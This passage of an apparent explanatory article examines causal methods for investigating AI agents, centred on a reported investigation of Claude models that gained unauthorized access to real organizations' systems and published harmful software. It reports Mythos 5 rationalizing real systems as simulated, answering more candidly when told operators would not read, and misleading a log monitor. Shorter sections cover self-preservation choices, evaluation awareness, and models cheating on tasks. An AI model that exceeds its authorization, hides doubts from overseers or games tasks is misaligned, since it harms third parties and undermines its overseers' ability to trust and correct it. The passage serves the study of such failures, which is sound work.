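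Misbehaviour increased most in accepting claims of authorization the model couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. In many of the most affected runs, the model noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

Researchers at UK AISI replicated an earlier version of the method on the blackmail scenario. According to gentic.news, some of their control directions affected behaviour as much as the directions for evaluation awareness did, so researchers can't attribute a change under steering to the intended concept without testing control directions too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a clearer result for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along a direction that separates tests from real use changed the model's behaviour on three unrelated tasks,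 and random directions of the same size reproduced none of the changes.

Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also have a different effect from strengthening it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing this suspicion in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model left the rate of self-preserving choices almost unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The suspicion can therefore reduce self-preserving choices, but it apparently had little effect when the model was not steered. Words indicating it appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered answers, so there may have been little to suppress.

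Anthropic also suppressed awareness of graders in a different version of Mythos 5 and found that this awareness affects how the model presents its work. The steered model hedged less, advertised its good conduct less, and said less often that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell. When the researchers instead made the training prompts more like real use, these habits also declined, but awareness of a grader fell only modestly. The habits therefore had other causes as well, which the steering experiment alone would not have revealed.

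### Directions that mean more than their label

A direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Zheng and colleagues produced an example while trying to make models better at finding the failed step in a log. They identified attention heads (components that move information between positions) that tended to attend to the labelled step, then fed the step those heads pointed to into the heads that write the answer. This raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on short runs from at most 14.3% with prompting to 30.2%. The model could use the information once the researchers supplied it, but evidently had not been using it well before.

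The labels given to features and directions are often too narrow as well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, steering an OpenAI model with features for sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering with features for scheming. A rise in that awareness is therefore poor evidence that the model is scheming. Anthropic mentions earlier work suggesting that its direction for distinguishing tests from conversation may also make a model friendlier.

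"Awareness of a test" may cover several things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that the user is testing the model's abilities from reasoning that the user is testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the test as one of ability. Suppressing both kinds of reasoning could therefore produce little overall change if their effects cancel out.

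Investigators can check a steering result by trying several directions for the same concept, comparing them with many controls, and seeing whether the direction is active in unsteered runs where the behaviour occurs. They can also compare steering with a change to the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a particular marker more often when a situation looks like a test. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering reduced it less. Telling the model that it was deployed also had a weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. If steering doesn't change a behaviour, it may have failed to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

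### Unnatural states and backups

Replacing or adding activations can put a model in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Copying activations from a real run is less likely to do this than setting them to zero, but it can still create a contradiction, such as when the text names one person and the copied activation represents another. When steering, researchers keep the strength low and check that the model still writes coherent text. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview, about the highest that rarely produced strange output, and 0.01 for Mythos 5. Low strengths reduce the risk of unrealistic states but may be too weak to reveal a real effect.

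A model may also detect the intervention. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected steering in 95.5% of cases with concepts it had not seen in training and named the concept in 71.2%. Models without this training may not detect steering, but one that did could take it as a sign of a test. Comparing against control directions of the same strength helps because the model might detect those too.

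Removing a component can have little effect because other components compensate for it. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 that copied a person's name into the answer, and other heads partly replaced them. As with Billy's rock and the attached file, the remedy is to hold the backup as it was in the original run or to disable both components. Steering has a similar problem because the clues remain in the prompt, and the model can again infer from them that it may be in a test. Anthropic steers at every layer, which makes that inference harder to repeat.

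### From one decision to a long run

Most patching experiments concern a single answer. For a 36-layer model and a log of 100,000 tokens, there are 3.6 million combinations of layer and position to patch, before counting individual features. The slope approximation used at OpenAI makes a first search feasible, but it estimates the probability of text the model has already written. It can't predict what the agent would do thirty steps later if it wrote something else.

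Once a patch changes a word, the two runs no longer line up, so the investigator can't keep copying activations position by position. Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't require a matching run. An investigator can steer the agent for the rest of a run and compare how often each outcome occurs with and without steering, but this measures only the total effect and doesn't show at which step the representation mattered.

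Anthropic's experiment on destructive actions made the problem manageable by cutting each log just before the action. This works only if the investigator has found the right step, but the decision may have come much earlier. An agent's model passes information from one step to the next through the text of the run, or through activations it can recompute from that text. An investigator can therefore use replay to find the step where the outcome changed, and patch activations only there.

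## One investigation that used all the methods

In 2026, Anthropic applied nearly all of these methods to the same few runs, so their results can be compared. The company had told several Claude models that they had no internet access during cybersecurity tests, but a configuration error left them connected, and the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

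Anthropic found the incidents by searching logs. A first search of about 141,000 runs found three incidents but missed a batch of runs that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The main experiments covered only the first three incidents.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

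Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that the internet was simulated. The company inferred this belief because the models had called the internet simulated in their reasoning. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an unreleased research model, had stopped without prompting once it recognized a real company.

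Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on August 31. By then the company suspected the models of motivated reasoning and recklessness, but had not determined whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations, but in this case the benign explanation came first and closer study undermined it.

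### What Mythos 5 wrote about the evidence

Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The investigators checked how the model's reasoning described each new piece of evidence about its surroundings. The reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in three cases, or about 1%. In 72% of cases it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the surroundings were real or simulated.

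In one of the three cases, the model wrote at action 81 that a website's defences resembled those of the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that going ahead on the real internet would be an attack and not okay. It then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

To test whether the model could interpret the evidence correctly, the investigators showed each tool result by itself to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances judged that 79% of the results came from real systems.

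The gap between 1% and 79% probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. They also saw each result without the prompt that ruled out internet access, and a model that trusts that prompt has some reason to think a realistic system is a good imitation. Giving the separate instances the original prompt as well would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

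The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads logs after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the logs included the reasoning, but about 50% when the investigators removed it and left the messages, tool calls and results. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

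### Questions put to the model

The investigators also cut the log off at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled Mythos 5's reply. When they asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of replies shortly after it committed to its plan, at around action 70. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, at around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the decline. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

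The system replaced the long history with a summary twice during the run. The acknowledgement rate fell after the first summary but jumped to about 40% after the second. The jump suggests that something in the accumulated history had been holding the rate down, but the earlier fall means that shortening the history does not reliably bring the doubt back.

Some of Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when the question included a promise that the reply was a private note operators would not read.

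When the model did admit some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no settled belief and worked out a new answer each time.

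### Weak signals in the activations

Anthropic used two tools, the natural-language autoencoder and the template lens, to compare Mythos 5's statements with its internal states. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

The template lens showed words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's output indicated that it was real. The output also described 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%) as rationalization, for example as building a justification for continuing. These descriptions may only reflect the text, because the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

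The company regards these results as inconclusive. It could have tested whether any hidden doubt affected the model's actions by steering the model towards or away from the idea that the internet was real.

### Evidence of reality changed the statements but not the actions

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, convincing it otherwise should stop the attack. The investigators tested this by editing the log and resampling the next five turns, with a Claude model supplying the tool results. They started from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and from action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the software. In one version they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and in another they added signs that the systems were fake.

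At action 67, evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays across all versions, and neither kind of evidence had a significant effect. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real service or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

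This is strong evidence against the simple form of the July explanation, because the edit changed the stated belief by 77 percentage points but did not change the behaviour. The stated belief may still be a poor measure of what the model represented internally. When the investigators added a question about possible effects on real people or systems, only 17% of replies acknowledged such effects after evidence that the situation was real, compared with 10% without an edit and 3% after evidence that it was fake. These figures combine both starting points and have wide, overlapping error bars.

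A blunter edit did change the behaviour. The investigators added one line to a tool result, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation. In replays with this line, the model never continued on its original course, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Part of the July explanation therefore still holds. Mythos 5 did not attack by its original route when it could no longer call the target simulated, but strongly suspecting that the target was real did not stop it. The line may also have worked partly by hinting at which systems the exercise covered. Testing a line that confirmed the host was real but included it in the exercise would help separate these effects.

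### Reminders that wear off

None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the investigators tested a reminder. They inserted a user message at different points before a harmful action, telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
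| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity override the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two models.

The drop after a single turn is large, but the later decline is less certain. All the percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests there may have been only 20 replays at each distance. With so few, the difference between 55% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

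The test of the older reminders may also have been unfair. If the turns after the reminder came from the original log, they showed the model ignoring it, and the model may have followed that example. Mythos 5 would seldom have written those turns itself after seeing the reminder, since it stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was recent. Inserting the reminder early and letting the model write all the later turns would test this explanation.

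In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The decay makes this less certain for a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Still, the company now asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions rather than claims about the environment, because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

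### The other two models

The research model spent much longer than Mythos 5 checking whether the internet was real, writing about 50,000 tokens before deciding that it was a replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate instance judged 66% of it real. Unlike Mythos 5, the research model admitted some bias in every follow-up answer. When the investigators replayed this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

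Later the agent recognized the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had considered an encouraging sign in July. The investigators replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, with several changes.

| Change to the research model's run | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Make the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Start its reasoning with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
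| Start its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Start its reasoning with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |

Evidence that the company was real contributed to the stop, but the original outcome was lucky. The model might have stopped later in the other replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the same disposition kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

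Another edit showed something that reading the log would not have established: the lack of a clear way to quit was one of the causes of the research model's behavior. The model's assigned target had shut down partway through the task, so the investigators added an instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of finding the target gone.

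Claude Opus 4.7 said its target was real in 89% of follow-up answers, but in 75% it also said it was authorized to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company, the model always acknowledged that it had none. The investigators edited the log to test both the belief that the target was real and the belief that access was authorized.

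| Change to Opus 4.7's run | Only read data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Add a record showing that the business has existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Add a notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Add a message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Its actions therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on further evidence that the target was real. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version. The notice reduced all actions against the target by 46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 28 to 64 if the replays were independent. Further evidence that the target was real could still have raised or lowered them by up to about 20 points.

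### Newer models in the same situations

The investigators also let newer models take over from Mythos 5 at action 67. On the next turn, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 in about 23%. But a model may respond differently to another model's history than to its own, and Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's run.

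Tests that are simulated from the beginning avoid the problem of borrowed history. In 150 runs of a test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. Whenever a model took such an action, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so these tests can't show what a model would do if it wrongly believed it was in a simulation. The automated tester was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

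### Searching the training for a cause

None of these experiments explains why Mythos 5 reasons this way. Anthropic looked for the origin in the model's training and found no single root cause. Milder versions of the biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. This decline is evidence that training did not steadily reward the habit. Only about 0.025% of episodes showed the model excusing bad behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated.

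One experiment did change the training. The company continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment environments, including impossible tasks where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. A model grader then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average score was 5.2 before the extra training, 2.8 after it, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

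Anthropic trained one candidate for release with early versions of these environments and one without. It released the one without because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment. The experiment supports that judgment as measured by the grader's score, based on 60 simulated runs per model. It is unknown whether the other candidate would have behaved better in the actual incident.

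Anthropic had also suspected that training on tasks where a model can cheat played a part. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models never did. Such training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the result doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5.

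### Which results Anthropic trusts

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the other methods, which is surprising because relying on written reasoning led to the mistake in July. It does so because its researchers have the most experience interpreting this evidence, and because resampling and interpretability results are sensitive to implementation details.

The preference makes more sense for choosing hypotheses than for testing them. Reading Opus 4.7's reasoning suggested that permission might matter more than reality. Resampling also answers a narrower question than the one the company most wanted to settle, which was whether the models were honest about their beliefs. It can show that an action depends on a cue without showing what the model believed about that cue.

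But experience with reading logs is a weak argument for relying on them to find out what the actions depended on. Nobody could have learned from the log that the research model's decision to stop had a 5.5% chance of happening, or that Mythos 5 would behave the same if given evidence that the situation was real.

People could not check all the labels from Anthropic's LLM graders, and some graders may have been too strict or too lenient. Anthropic therefore has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where such errors tend to cancel. The resampling experiments are comparisons of this kind, but the finding that 1% of actions treated the evidence as real is an absolute rate.

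Resampling also had weaknesses unrelated to the graders. A Claude model invented the tool results in the longer replays, and an unrealistic result could have changed what the model under study did next. The replays also began with the earlier misconduct still in the log, so a model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing a pattern. This matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparisons, since both versions in each comparison shared the same history.

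### Investigations from outside

A separate incident allows a partial check by another team. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI test. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This agrees with the resampling result that Mythos 5's actions could be inconsistent with its statements about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar behaviour in models from other companies,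 and they recommended treating misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

Newer models behaved better in this case too, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

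Anthropic signed an agreement about the incidents in its own tests with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks from around September 9 and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

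METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic since then, but neither investigates the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident report, outsiders may learn METR's conclusions without being able to check the experiments behind them.

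The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks these investigations require. Investigators should be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and ask whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

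## What experiments on an agent cannot determine

Better tools could fix many of the problems with replays, edits and patches, but some questions would stay open even if every experiment worked perfectly and the investigator could run the agent a million times.

### Two agents that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose an agent reviews the same loan application many times. It approves the loan in half of its runs under prompt A and in half under prompt B. The table shows two structural causal models of this agent. Both represent its randomness as a fair coin toss.

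| Coin toss | Model 1, prompt A | Model 1, prompt B | Model 2, prompt A | Model 2, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Approve | Approve | Approve | Decline |
| Tails | Decline | Decline | Decline | Approve |

Each run uses one prompt and one toss, so nobody sees what the same toss would have produced under the other prompt. An investigator who sets the prompt and records the decision will find a 50% approval rate under each prompt, whichever model is true.

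If the agent approved the loan under prompt A in a given run, the chance that prompt B would have changed that decision is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. If an agent followed model 2 in 30% of its runs and model 1 in the rest, the chance would be 0.3. The approval rates would be the same in all three cases.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) gives a medical version, in which a patient took a drug and died. In one model the patient would have died without the drug too, and in the other they would have survived. A clinical trial would find no effect under either model.

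They also prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the results of all possible experiments leave some counterfactual question open. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist, such as an agent that always approves under prompt A and always declines under prompt B, because no random draw affects its decision.

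Investigators can still answer some counterfactual questions despite the theorem. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* sets out which counterfactual probabilities they can calculate from experiments and a diagram of what affects what.

### How far experiments narrow the answer

The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the outcome with the cause and $p_0$ the rate without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that if there is no confounding,

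$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1},$$

and that the two rates alone can't justify a narrower range. The table applies this to the loan agent and to examples from earlier sections, ignoring sampling error.

| Outcome and possible cause | Rate with it | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, prompt A rather than B | 50% | 50% | 0–100% |
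| Refund, planted instruction | 90% | 5% | 94–100% |
| Whistleblowing, ethical content | 65% | 35% | 46–100% |
| Whistleblowing, company in Myanmar rather than Sweden | 65% | 59% | 9–63% |

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if the exposure more than doubled the risk. Doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%. The ethical content multiplied the rate of whistleblowing by only 1.86, so it would fail this test, even though every case of whistleblowing may have depended on it.

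If the cause never prevents the outcome, the probability of necessity equals its lower limit. For the refund agent, this condition means that the planted instruction never stops a refund the agent would otherwise have paid. That is doubtful, because a suspicious sentence could make the agent more cautious in a few runs. You can't detect such runs from the refund rates when the instruction causes many more refunds than it prevents.

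Combining logs with experiments can sometimes answer questions that neither could answer alone. Suppose a clerk normally sends half of a bank's applications to prompt A, where the agent approves them all, and the rest to prompt B, where it declines them all. In an experiment, the bank runs every application through prompt B, and the agent approves half. These must be the ones the clerk would have sent to prompt A, since the agent declines the others under prompt B. So none of the original approvals depended on prompt A. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow the range of possible answers further.

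### What the agent would have written

Unlike a patient, an agent gets its randomness from a computer, so a developer can record and reuse the random numbers. Reusing them does not show which of the two loan models is correct, because the result depends on the sampler, the part of the software that uses random numbers to choose a token from the model's probabilities.

An inverse-transform sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, then draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose the probability of "approve" is 51% under prompt A and 49% under prompt B. If "approve" always comes first, its stretch ends at 0.51 under A and at 0.49 under B. Only random numbers between 0.49 and 0.51 give different decisions under the two prompts, so prompt B would have changed about 4% of the approvals under A.

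Now suppose the sampler puts the most probable token first. Random numbers from 0 to 0.51 then give "approve" under prompt A and "decline" under prompt B, and the rest give the reverse, so prompt B would have changed every approval. For each prompt, both samplers produce the same approval rate, but the share of approvals that prompt B would have changed is 4% with one sampler and 100% with the other, which are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range.

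With more than two options, the answers vary even more. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes. Here are their probabilities with an agent's actions as the outcomes:

| | Apologize | Refund | Escalate | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Changed prompt | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

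The agent chose "refund" under the original prompt. The next table shows what it would have done under the changed prompt, according to five methods.

| Method | Action under the changed prompt |
|---|---|
| Inverse transform, in the order above | Escalate |
| Inverse transform, with the last two actions swapped | Decline |
| Gumbel-max | Refund (77%) or decline (23%) |
| Maximal coupling | Refund |
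| New run with fresh randomness | Decline (50%), refund (25%) or escalate (25%) |

Gumbel-max gives each token its own random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the method picks each token with exactly that token's probability. Maximal coupling links the draws in the two runs so that both runs pick the same token as often as possible.

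The first answer is strange, because the changed prompt makes escalation less likely and leaves the chance of a refund the same. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome may change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original outcome. Gumbel-max always meets this condition, but they stress that no data can show that Gumbel-max is the right mechanism. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max always raises the probability of the token the model actually wrote. In this example, it raises the probability of a refund from 25% to 77%.

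Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a Gumbel-max sampler into two small models. The sampler stores the state of the random number generator at every token, because reusing only the original seed could match the random numbers to the wrong positions if the length of the text changed. If nobody recorded the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer values that could have produced the observed text.

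A company that used such a sampler could calculate what its agent would have written with the same random numbers. But a different sampler might have given a different answer, even though the agent would have behaved the same way on average. Beckers avoids this dependence by treating the sampling as truly random and running the agent again. For the loan agent, this gives a 50% chance that prompt B would have changed the decision. Investigators who report a counterfactual for a single run should therefore state which method they used.

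### How often shared randomness gives the same token

Mahale measured how often two runs choose the same token when they share their randomness but have different token probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. At a distance of 0.18, with 32 possible tokens, the runs chose the same token 82% of the time with maximal coupling, 41% with inverse transform, and 9% when the sampler sorted tokens by probability.

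Only the maximal coupling figure holds generally, because it always equals one minus the distance between the distributions. At the same distance, agreement under inverse transform ranged from 63% to 0.4% as Mahale varied the number of tokens and how concentrated the probabilities were. Even with 32 tokens, agreement was 60% instead of 41% when Mahale created the difference between the distributions in another way. Mahale used artificial distributions and didn't test a language model.

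Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, tested real models by comparing systems that ran the same model with slightly different arithmetic. They counted only tokens where the model was less than 99% certain. At a distance of 0.0122, the systems disagreed on 3.7% of tokens with inverse transform and 1.6% with Gumbel-max, while the lowest possible rate was 1.2%. If disagreements were independent, two systems would match on 100 such tokens in a row 2% of the time with inverse transform and 21% of the time with Gumbel-max.

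Gumbel-max also guarantees that the two draws agree at least (1 − d)/(1 + d) of the time at distance d, or about 70% at Mahale's distance of 0.18. Maximal coupling does better but requires both sets of probabilities at every draw, so the investigator has to run the model on both the original and the changed text.

### Questions that experiments can answer

The two-model problem doesn't affect average effects over many runs. A bank choosing between prompts A and B needs only their approval rates, which are the same in both models. The problem also doesn't affect the drops in an agent's chance of success that Shen and colleagues measured, because those are differences between averages.

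A total effect that keeps the original randomness isn't reliable, because it can depend on the rule for using the random draw. In Mahale's four-step chain, the decisive retrieval sometimes scored zero because the tool call had reversed the retrieval's result. A different rule could give the tool call the same probabilities but change the retrieval's score in those runs to a magnitude of 0.25.

Counterfactuals for single runs can still help investigators choose which cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis and examined a computer-generated treatment policy that looked better than the doctors' treatment but was worse. Using Gumbel-max, they picked out the 10% of patients who had died but, according to their model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One of these patients' full records revealed the flaw. The policy would have stopped treatment while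 the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model had wrongly predicted recovery because it had no data on blood sugar.

### Several explanations of the same network

An investigator with a network's weights can see every activation and repeat every calculation, so no randomness remains hidden. But several descriptions of what the network is doing may pass the same causal tests.

Suppose an agent escalates a case when exactly one of two checks fails. It might compute whether only the first failed and whether only the second failed, and escalate if either is true. Or it might compute whether at least one failed and whether both failed, and escalate if at least one did but not both. If one layer contains the results of both checks, an investigator may be able to find either pair of variables there, depending on how they interpret the activations.

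In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched for alternative explanations of the same behaviour in very small networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the same causal tests, and one algorithm could match several parts of a network.

Sutter and colleagues proved a stronger result the same year. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Their mappings achieved a perfect score on a language task even with randomly initialized models that could not do the task. An investigator who uses a complicated mapping can therefore attribute to the network computation that the mapping performs.

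One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as those that match each variable to a direction in the activations. This rules out many false matches, but it assumes that networks store information that way. Another is to test the mapping on inputs that weren't used to find it. A mapping that merely memorized the right answers should fail on new names or new kinds of refund request. However, more than one explanation can generalize well, so this test doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

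Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If a company only wants to stop improper refunds, any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of its changes may be enough. If two explanations disagree about a situation the company cares about, it can test that situation. But *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the causal hierarchy theorem to simplified models, so even a simplified model that predicts every experiment correctly may be wrong about single runs.

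### Why behaviour leaves motive open

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, formally defines intention. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer that action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose an agent deletes its monitoring code, and an investigator suspects that it only wanted to make the program faster. The investigator could make the program equally fast with or without the code. If the agent then leaves the code alone, that is evidence that speed was the reason.

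A test that guarantees an outcome works only if the agent believes the guarantee and the investigator has thought of the right outcome. Tests may also fail to separate two motives because the outcomes always occur together. For example, an agent that wants to help customers and one that wants high ratings will behave the same way as long as helpful answers get high ratings. Further tests can separate these two, but other motives will fit the new results equally well. An agent that wants to appear harmless can also pass every test it recognizes as a test.

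*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths in general, but often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The investigators concluded that it had shown poor judgement rather than deliberately cheated. But a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn.

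The same post proposes testing investigators on two models that take the same harmful action for different reasons. In a trial version, one model has secret instructions to send $500 to an email address that differs by one letter from a friend's. The other tries to repay the friend, and the experimenters then edit its log so that the wrong address appears throughout. A good investigator should incriminate only the first model. The test would measure how often investigators are right about planted motives, but natural motives may be harder to identify.

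A model may not have a single motive. The post raises the possibility that one circuit drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. Investigators can still measure when the action occurs. For example, they found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles and that prompting it to stop was very hard, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. This helps predict when the model will cheat, whatever its motive.

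### Which training produced the behaviour

Experiments that edit a prompt, a log or an activation leave the model's weights unchanged. They can show that a planted instruction caused a refund, but not why the model follows such instructions. Two models could respond identically to every prompt even if one learned its responses from human examples and the other from rewards. To find out what training contributed, an investigator has to change the training or estimate the effect of changing it.

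Data attribution estimates this effect without training the model again. One method, based on influence functions, estimates how removing a training example z would change a quantity m, such as the log-probability of a refund:

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z),$$

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example, and H describes how the average loss over all the training examples curves as the weights change. The gradients ∇m and ∇ℓ(z) show how m and the loss respond to small changes in the weights. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of H to apply this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

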